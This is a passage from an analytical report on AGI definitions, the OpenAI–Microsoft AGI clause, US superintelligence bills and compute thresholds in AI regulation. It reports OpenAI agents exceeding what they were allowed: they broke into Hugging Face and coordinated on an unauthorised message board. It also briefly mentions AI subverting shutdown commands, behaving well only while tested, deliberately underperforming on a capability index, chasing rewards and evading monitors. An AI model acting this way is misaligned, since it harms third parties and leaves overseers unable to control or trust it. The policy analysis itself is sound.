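Another of OpenAI's questions resembles Cotra's removal test. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the coding agents. Parity would require them to prefer the agents to all of their colleagues. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to say they would trade away their whole team, but the answer suggests that AI in autumn 2026 was very valuable and still short of parity.

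### Three companies, three measures

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

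Anthropic's own models rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Even with a score of 100% at AL4, an AI would still have a supervisor for every task, so it wouldn't satisfy a strict reading of "alone".

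In October, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in AI progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the code. But a month later, the company's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

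The figures from OpenAI (46%), Anthropic (26%) and Google DeepMind (12% or zero) measure different things, and one company could get all of these results at once. If AI did half of the labour in a research project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would finish only twice as fast. If most of the time went on waiting for chips to run experiments, it would finish hardly any sooner. OpenAI says much the same about its own figures, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

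Amodei's definition doesn't include the pace of research, so Google DeepMind's finding doesn't count against it. The finding matters more for Cotra's and the AI Futures Project's milestones, which depend on AI speeding up AI development.

### Thousands of agents, and perhaps millions

In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If they worked at ten times human speed, and around the clock rather than 40 hours a week, they would equal 30,000 × 10 × 4.2, or about 1.3 million full-time workers. That is 3% of the 42 million at the low end of Amodei's scale clause. Customers run many more copies, and Anthropic could presumably give its own staff the chips that customers use. Outsiders can't tell whether the total number of copies reaches millions.

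The software rewrites allow a rough check of the speed clause. GitHub's engineer thought a team would have needed one to two years for work that took three and a half months, which makes the project about three to seven times faster. That is below Amodei's minimum of ten times. AI writes individual lines of code far faster than that, but the engineer's work, the reviews and the testing all took human time.

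The most striking case of cooperation came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Amodei's clause requires only that copies can work together on one task as people would. These agents did so without anyone telling them to, though nobody knows whether a million could.

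There is much less evidence on whether AI meets the tools clause. OpenAI's agents launch and monitor training runs on large clusters of chips, which is a way of controlling equipment. But Amodei had laboratories and robots in mind, and software companies' reports on their own research contain little about either.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

People spent much of 2026 arguing about whether AGI already existed, usually without saying which model they meant. The main verdicts look less contradictory when each is listed with its date and the system it refers to.

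| Who | When | Systems in view | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Around the end of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Basically AGI |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Not AGI |
| Four academics in *Nature* | February 2026 | Systems of early 2026 | Human-level intelligence has arrived |
| Todd | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Not AGI |
| Huang and Brockman | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AGI |
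| Mollick | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Almost, or "Jagged AGI" |

Ball and Cotra disagreed about whether Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra argued in Planned Obsolescence that it didn't, giving the example that it couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. She also thought it couldn't learn on the job and lacked a flexible long-term memory, which would explain why AI beat experts at one-off tasks but did badly at long, open-ended ones.

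Todd gave a longer list of things that AI did worse than almost anyone, including navigating simple websites, dealing with people who were trying to cheat it, and learning from more than about a week of experience. Some people replied that the intelligence was already there and only needed the right software around it. Todd thought this was partly wrong, and added that AGI doesn't exist yet if nobody has built that software.

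He also put AI below human experts at novel research, but within months it was solving mathematical problems that they had failed to solve. His complaint about projects lasting more than a couple of days has held up better, because people still directed the long projects of 2026. So anyone who quotes his verdict in December should check which of his reasons still apply.

Among the sceptics, Todd also called it "rhetorically deflationary" to insist that AGI is already here, because people will look around, see a fairly normal world, and conclude that AGI was never a big deal. Cotra cared less about the label. She thought AI could survive without people within ten years, and expected that many people who say AGI has already arrived would find that crazy, so agreeing on the word would not resolve the important disagreement.

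People who thought AGI had arrived mostly cited how much AI knows and how many different problems it can solve, while those who disagreed mostly cited its weak memory and reliability and its difficulty with long projects. Both observations were largely correct. They looked like opposite answers when framed in terms of "AGI", but they fall under different clauses of Amodei's definition.

### What became of the forecast

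As of September 2026, Amodei had not claimed that powerful AI existed. In January he wrote that humanity was "about to be handed" almost unimaginable power. In June he thought powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with more computing power for "only a year or two longer", which suggests a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer (Amodei, 2026). Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he saw AI beginning to improve itself, though not yet autonomously. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as hoping to gain "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". He evidently thought models had not yet reached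 those levels, though he wrote this before Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Amodei's 2024 forecast is hard to prove wrong because he said only that powerful AI *could* come as early as 2026. Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025, giving late 2026 or early 2027. The estimate Amodei gave in June 2026 is a few months to over a year later than that. If companies now slow down as he asks, the date will move again, for reasons unrelated to how well he understood the technology.

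### The verdict in December 2026

| Part of the definition | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proves unsolved theorems | Met | Riemann hypothesis, 32 of 100 much-discussed problems |
| Smarter than laureates in most fields | Cannot tell | Strong in mathematics, thin where experiments are slow |
| Has a remote worker's interfaces | Met | Agents handle text, images, audio and a computer screen |
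| Beats the best humans at every remote task | Not met | People still supply most central ideas in AI research |
| Works alone for hours or days | Partly met | 46% and 35% unaided success at OpenAI |
| Works alone for weeks | Not met | People directed the longest projects |
| Controls laboratory equipment and robots | Cannot tell | Most public evidence is about work on computers |
| Runs in millions of copies | Cannot tell | 30,000 agents on one Anthropic platform |
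| Works at 10 to 100 times human speed | Partly met | Yes for reading and writing, three to seven times for a large rewrite |
| Copies cooperate | Partly met | Hundreds of agents joined one attack, nothing known about millions |

The list is enough to show that powerful AI did not exist in December 2026, because a system must have all six properties and AI clearly lacked at least one. Someone who thinks Claude is already smarter than any laureate can still accept this, since nobody has shown Claude working alone for weeks. Ball and Cotra could not reach agreement this way under OpenAI's definition, because it contained only one phrase for them to agree or disagree with, "most economically valuable work".

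The definition will be less helpful once AI can work alone for weeks. Whether a system qualifies might then depend on whether Amodei meant literally that AI must outdo the best humans at *every* remote task, including making films, or was exaggerating. Anthropic's 2025 submission to the White House leaves out that sentence and the mention of millions of copies. A company could therefore announce that it had built powerful AI under the submission's definition, even if the system didn't meet the one in Amodei's essay.

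## AGI and superintelligence as terms in contracts, orders and bills

Until April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied payments and licences to the arrival of AGI. The two companies revised that arrangement twice before dropping it. While it was in force, Greg Brockman's opinion on whether AGI had arrived could have mattered a great deal. By September 2026, when he and Jensen Huang declared that it had, little depended on whether they were right.

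### A licence that would end at AGI

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019. In its announcement, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, which suited OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

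It probably also made the deal easier to sign. A company that thinks AGI is decades away expects to lose little by agreeing to give up its rights when AGI arrives, while a company that thinks AGI is close expects to keep what it values most. Each side could believe it had the better deal without the two agreeing on what AGI meant.

OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but it is hard to prove or disprove that a system does so. OpenAI's board would decide whether AGI had been reached, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Fortune (2025) mentions reports that Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, worried about a premature declaration. The worry was reasonable because OpenAI would benefit from declaring AGI.

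A 2023 agreement added a financial test for AGI. The companies didn't publish it, but The Information described it in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI's early investors had agreed to cap their profits at about $100 billion in total. Under the test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" that amount.

This is a poor definition of intelligence, because a model might stop being AGI without getting any worse. That could happen if a rival gave away an equally good model and OpenAI could no longer charge much for its own. The definition does make sense as protection for an investor, since Microsoft would not lose its rights until OpenAI had the means to pay everything it might owe. But the word "ability" left room for argument. OpenAI would not have to earn the money first, so somebody would have to forecast the earnings.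 The reported wording also has no time limit, so it does not distinguish a system that could earn $100 billion in a year from one that would need 20 years.

### The expert panel

On October 28, 2025, the companies addressed OpenAI's conflict of interest in deciding whether it had achieved AGI. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement didn't name the experts or explain how they would decide.

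A panel can fix bias but not a vague definition. If the experts had used the charter's wording, they could have disagreed in good faith, as Dean Ball and Ajeya Cotra did over Claude Opus 4.5. The process also began with a declaration by OpenAI, so the panel could block a premature one but apparently could do nothing if OpenAI didn't make one.

Less now depended on the panel's verdict, however, because the companies had begun to replace AGI with dates. They went further six months later.

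| What was at stake | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence, and exclusive sale of OpenAI's API (software access to its models) on Microsoft's cloud | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
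| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

### Why dates replaced the concept

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI and Microsoft both explained the new terms as offering flexibility, certainty and greater predictability.

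Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft came to $5 billion a year from the start of 2027. If Microsoft expected the panel to verify AGI at the end of 2036, it would expect to receive another $50 billion. If OpenAI expected verification at the end of 2027, it would expect to pay $5 billion. If payments instead ended at the end of 2030, both would expect a total of $20 billion, whatever they believed about AI.

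The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. This was the immediate reason for renegotiating, rather than a disagreement over the meaning of AGI. Still, the companies chose to drop the concept during the talks, only two months after confirming in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged.

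Using fixed dates has a drawback too. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will keep its licence for more than four years afterwards, though no longer an exclusive one, whereas the 2019 agreement would have ended it at once. On the other hand, when Brockman said that he personally thought GPT-6 Astra was AGI, Microsoft's lawyers didn't have to work out whether his remark began a formal declaration.

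Amodei's definition of powerful AI might have worked better in the contract, at least at first, because a panel could have ruled in 2026 that OpenAI's models failed the autonomy clause. But the scale clause depends on computing power, and OpenAI rents a lot of it from Microsoft. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion worth. Microsoft might have been able to delay the end of its own rights by supplying fewer chips. The version Anthropic sent to the White House would not have had this flaw because it leaves out the number of copies.

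### When a spam filter is Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text and describes the aim as improving the technology's poor public image. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes, and agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

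For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence", which comes from section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This covers both GPT-6 Astra and a spam filter, which predicts whether a message is junk. Officials can apply the definition easily, but they can't use it to distinguish between the two systems.

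The definition may change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities described in the order's first section. That section describes systems that "amplify human ingenuity" and help people achieve what was previously impossible in science and medicine, a description that also fits older tools such as the microscope. The deadline was November 28, and there seem to have been no reports by early December that the White House had published a proposal. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order leaves open whether the proposal will be public.

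Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and doing so could have larger effects than the renaming. Federal laws on AI research and technical standards rely on the current definition. If Congress replaced it with one that only the most advanced systems met, those laws could stop covering simpler systems. Arnold & Porter finds that the order changes very little, since it places no duties on private companies and carries no penalties.

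Trump has since suggested that companies may have to use the term too. In November, after a Fox News host kept saying "artificial intelligence", he wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would "soon be making that term mandatory". IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that Trump didn't explain who would have to use it. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details.

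According to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the SEC could issue guidance and have its staff question companies that use the old term. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, with an analysis of its costs and benefits, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Such a rule might also leave investors less informed, because a company that warned of "risks from super intelligence" could mean mistakes by its customer-service chatbot or the loss of human control over AI.

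### A bill to ban what the president wants to encourage

Politicians were already using "superintelligence" in both senses a week before Trump signed the order. On September 22 he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." The next day Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Casar's reply that superintelligence could kill countless people and that Trump wants to encourage it. Trump appears to have meant AI in general, while Casar meant machines too powerful for people to control.

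The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

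The sponsors changed their definition in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the earlier wording, and a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* gives the later one. In both versions, a system meets the definition if it satisfies either of two criteria, the first about general ability and the second about danger.

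| | Summary of September 3 | Release of September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" human cognitive performance | "exceeds" human cognitive performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that developers could easily modify to reach that level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Danger | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

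The first criterion became much narrower. Ordinary chatbots can match people across a broad range of tasks, so the earlier wording would probably have banned products that millions of people already use. The new department would also have had to supervise their destruction, because that is one of its duties.

Even the later wording sets a low bar for superintelligence. It differs from Google DeepMind's definition of AGI mainly in requiring a system to exceed human performance rather than match it. Richard Ngo's definition of superintelligence requires a system to outdo all of humanity working together. Sanders and Casar would ban something close to what others call AGI, which several companies say they are trying to build. They may well intend this, but a voter who supports a ban on "superintelligence" might imagine a far more capable system.

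Another bill uses similar language for a milder purpose, and nobody would go to prison because a system fitted its description. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists three things the programme would look for in systems approaching superintelligence: working autonomously for long periods, matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, and potentially modifying themselves to escape human control. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the programme is meant to give Congress empirical data on which to base regulation.

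### Could a court rule on GPT-6 Astra?

GPT-6 Astra is a good test for all of these definitions, because people already disagree about whether it is AGI.

| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | Much economically valuable work is physical |
| Profit test of 2023 | Unclear | Needs a forecast of profits over an unknown period |
| "Super Intelligence" in the 2026 order | Yes | None, but a spam filter meets it too |
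| Sanders–Casar, general ability, September 3 | Almost certainly | None, but so do many older chatbots |
| Sanders–Casar, general ability, September 23 | Unclear | Which humans, and how to count domains |
| Sanders–Casar, danger | Probably not | No safe way to test it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Unclear | "Long periods", "most domains" and "potentially" |

Under the later Sanders–Casar wording, a prosecutor could quote Brockman and point to Astra's near-perfect scores on tests of advanced mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles and hacking. The defence could reply with OpenAI's figures on how often its agents failed to finish research tasks unaided. Both sides' evidence would be sound, but before weighing it the judge would have to decide whether "human" means a typical adult or an expert, and whether mathematics counts as one domain or dozens. Those choices would largely determine the outcome, and the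 published definition doesn't help with either.

The danger criterion would also be difficult to rule on, because nobody can safely let an AI try to overthrow the government. A regulator would have to test the component abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and then judge whether together they would let the AI succeed. A million copies of a model might threaten a government even if one copy would not, and the sponsors' definition doesn't specify how many to consider.

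However, this criterion has the important advantage of covering a system that could design a pandemic, even if it was bad at everything else. A ban based only on general ability would miss such a system.

The sponsors' first announcement included a criterion that was easier to check. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, extended the ban to systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". Testers can order a system to shut down in many different situations and record what it does. A system that recognised the test might behave well only while being tested, but people could at least agree on what counted as a failure. By September 23, this ability was no longer a reason to ban AI systems and was instead on a list of things that the new department would remove from them.

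### When a vague word is good enough

Lawmakers sometimes have good reasons to be vague. A precise definition can go out of date, as happened to Metaculus's AGI question, which was tied to the Loebner Prize. It also shows developers exactly where to stop to avoid the rules. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to cars, medicines and software that nobody had imagined when judges first used the phrase, and "superintelligence" could likewise stretch to cover new kinds of AI. Vagueness can also help a bill pass, since legislators who would disagree about the details can still vote for it.

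The comparison with "reasonable care" is limited because judges have many earlier decisions about what care is reasonable, and most people agree about the obvious cases. No such decisions exist for superintelligence, and well-informed people disagree even about whether AGI, supposedly the lower threshold, has already arrived. Whoever made the first ruling would therefore have an almost free choice.

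A vague definition causes more problems in a law with criminal penalties. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so a developer facing 20 years in prison would surely challenge the definition. Until a court ruled, careful companies might stop work on harmless systems, and reckless ones might continue and rely on lawyers to defend them.

How much vagueness is acceptable depends on the consequences of the decision and who makes it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a mistaken "yes" would at worst lead to an unnecessary evaluation, and testers could revise their view as they learned more. A mistaken "yes" from the Microsoft panel would have moved large sums from one company to another, perhaps permanently. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a mistaken "yes" could send someone to prison and destroy a useful system, while a mistaken "no" could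 allow the catastrophe its sponsors fear.

Congress often handles this by passing a broad law and having an agency write the detailed rules, which are easier to update than a statute. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could publish a list of domains, choose the humans for comparison and specify the tests. Developers would then know what the ban covered, although that would depend heavily on who ran the department.

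Better rules would still leave a timing problem. The bill would prohibit developing superintelligence as well as deploying it, but a developer can't measure what a model can do until the model is at least partly trained. A company could break the law in good faith and find out only when it tested the model. To prevent that, regulators would need to act on something the company knows before training starts, such as how much computing power it plans to use.

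## Compute thresholds, capability criteria and danger thresholds in regulation

The European Union, California and New York already have rules for the most advanced AI. These rules apply to models whose training takes more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, which a company can estimate before training starts. They don't depend on a definition of AGI.

### Two lines, a factor of ten apart

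The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to judge, Article 51 has the European Commission presume that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the company must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

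California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The compute threshold is part of the definition, not just evidence of some other property, so a developer whose foundation model exceeds it can't argue that the model isn't a frontier model. Anyone who releases such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

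The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 combined thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and its revenue test.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* why California's SB 53 asks fairly little of companies. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore makes companies produce evidence about risks, which officials can check and use to write better rules later. A crude threshold is easier to accept in a law like this because misclassifying a model mostly leads to unnecessary paperwork or a missing report.

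The EU can change its compute threshold faster than California can. The European Commission can do so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The AI Act cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. In California, the legislature has to amend the law. The state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027.

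### A model between the lines

Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and 33 trillion tokens of training text. A common rule of thumb for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

which here gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or about 8 × 10²⁵. That is eight times the European line and four-fifths of the Californian one. The Commission would presume systemic risk, but in California the same model would not be a frontier model at all.

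The company then improves the model with reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers, using another 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Both laws count later training as well as the original run, so the total is now 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model also qualifies as a frontier model under California's law. The European count also includes the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

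Neither total includes the operations used when customers run the finished model. Two customers who let the same model run for different lengths of time on a task could get quite different abilities from it, even though its training figure is the same.

### At the frontier, but not a "frontier model"

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high.

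Models that are at the frontier in the ordinary sense can therefore fall outside California's definition of "frontier model". SB 53 still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold, because the duty to have a safety framework falls on the developer. But the duty to publish information on release applies to each frontier model separately, so the law wouldn't require it for models below the threshold.

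"Most" allows for exceptions, which may be the models that matter most. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above 10²⁶ without contradicting the statement. He had earlier estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶, but he now thinks several of them were below 10²⁶.

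His mistake is easy to understand because outsiders have to estimate compute indirectly. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates Mythos's training compute from its electricity supply. A supply of 300 megawatts runs about 200,000 H100 chips, which together perform about 4 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second. Three months at 40% of full speed comes to roughly 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If the run instead lasted six weeks at 20%, the total would be a quarter of that, and nobody outside the company knows which is right.

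On the same day, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said that relying on this threshold alone had already left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

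David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In October he warned that a draft bill from Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that the cost could hurt smaller developers and favour rich ones, and that 10²⁵ FLOPs was about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison, at least for its own models. The concern about cost is still reasonable, but a revenue test like California's would address much of it.

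### How fast a compute line ages

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse proxy for capability as training gets more efficient. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) used test results to separate gains due to more compute from gains due to better methods. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability.

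At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in a little over 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). A capability that took 10²⁶ operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ by early December 2026. Lowering California's threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic wants, would therefore offset about 15 months of this decline. The sixfold figure is an average, and a single change in method can cause a larger drop at once. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less compute in its first stage of training than GPT-4.5 had, although GPT-5 was the better model.

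The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of "high-performance computers". The initial threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second, and according to the Institute for Law & AI, officials had to update it six times within a decade as ordinary computers got faster. The institute calls the general problem "governance misspecification", meaning that the law regulates a proxy that gradually diverges from what lawmakers cared about.

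Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to catch every model that could help someone make a weapon, the threshold should fall about sixfold a year, because a model trained with less compute can be just as dangerous. If they only want to catch the most advanced models, it should track the compute used to train those models, which may be rising. The European definition of high-impact capabilities takes the second approach, comparing a model with the best ones available. A model could therefore stop meeting the definition because others had overtaken it, even though it was as dangerous as before.

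### The case for counting anyway

Unlike the results of any test, a model's training compute can be estimated before the model exists, because the company has to choose the model's size and reserve the chips months ahead. Officials could therefore ask for safeguards while the company can still put them in place, and the company would know from the start which rules applied.

Training compute is also easy to calculate, and two engineers with the same training records would get nearly the same answer. A judge could use logs and invoices to decide whether a model had exceeded a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only if the company handed over those records.

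A developer can stay under the threshold by aiming for 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but it then has to give up some training or find a more efficient method. More efficient methods are the more serious problem for the threshold, because every developer wants them anyway.

Compute also matters for international agreements, since governments can find large data centres more easily than they can inspect software. The LessWrong user backslashN fears that Anthropic's disclosure weakens this approach. The Plan A proposal would let developers publish better training methods, assuming that inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if smaller clusters are enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient, in which case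 matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. Even if he is right, the requirement will fall when methods improve again.

### Replacing the count with a score

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* to measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens, and a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. A more efficient training method yields a lower loss from the same compute, so this measure would reflect gains that don't show up in a count of operations.

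By this measure, OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who was unsure that this was the right metric but thought it was much better than compute alone.

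Kaplan made his disclosure about compute in reply to this proposal. He objected that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now accounts for much of what models can do. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures he used, which pair the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on an index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
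|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had admitted this weakness, along with the difficulty of comparing developers who test on different data, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Kaplan adds that a limit could do harm by pushing developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning. He worries about this because badly designed rewards can teach an AI agent to chase its score or pursue the wrong goals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

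He would instead combine three measures: a capability score taken after all training is finished, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index; direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it; and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

The index treats each test as having a difficulty and each model as having an ability, and estimates both from the results, with

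expected score = σ(steepness × (ability − difficulty)),

the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. This lets Epoch AI put models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. A law could then set its line at, say, 150, and a more efficient training method would no longer slip a model underneath.

The meaning of a score of 150 depends on who runs the index. A page of notes titled *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic runs its own version, with about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Anthropic's scores, including those in the table, can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's public ones. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* also warns that developers can train for the tests. A developer that wanted to stay under a legal limit would instead have an incentive to make its model do badly, which is easy to do.

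The index may be better at detecting a change in the pace of progress than at marking a fixed threshold. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. However, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the 2024 acceleration seen in both the index and METR's time horizons may come from a flaw that the two measures share.

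Kaplan's figures mean that a regulator can no longer assume that the most capable models are the ones above the 10²⁶ threshold. A lower threshold would still work fairly well for deciding which models to examine, but his objection undermines using any threshold to exempt every model below it.

### The Commission's power to look past the number

The AI Act already has a way to reach models below its line. Article 51 and Annex XIII let the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII tells it what to consider:

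- the number of parameters, the training data, and the compute, cost, time or energy that training took
- what the model takes in and puts out, such as text, images or biological sequences
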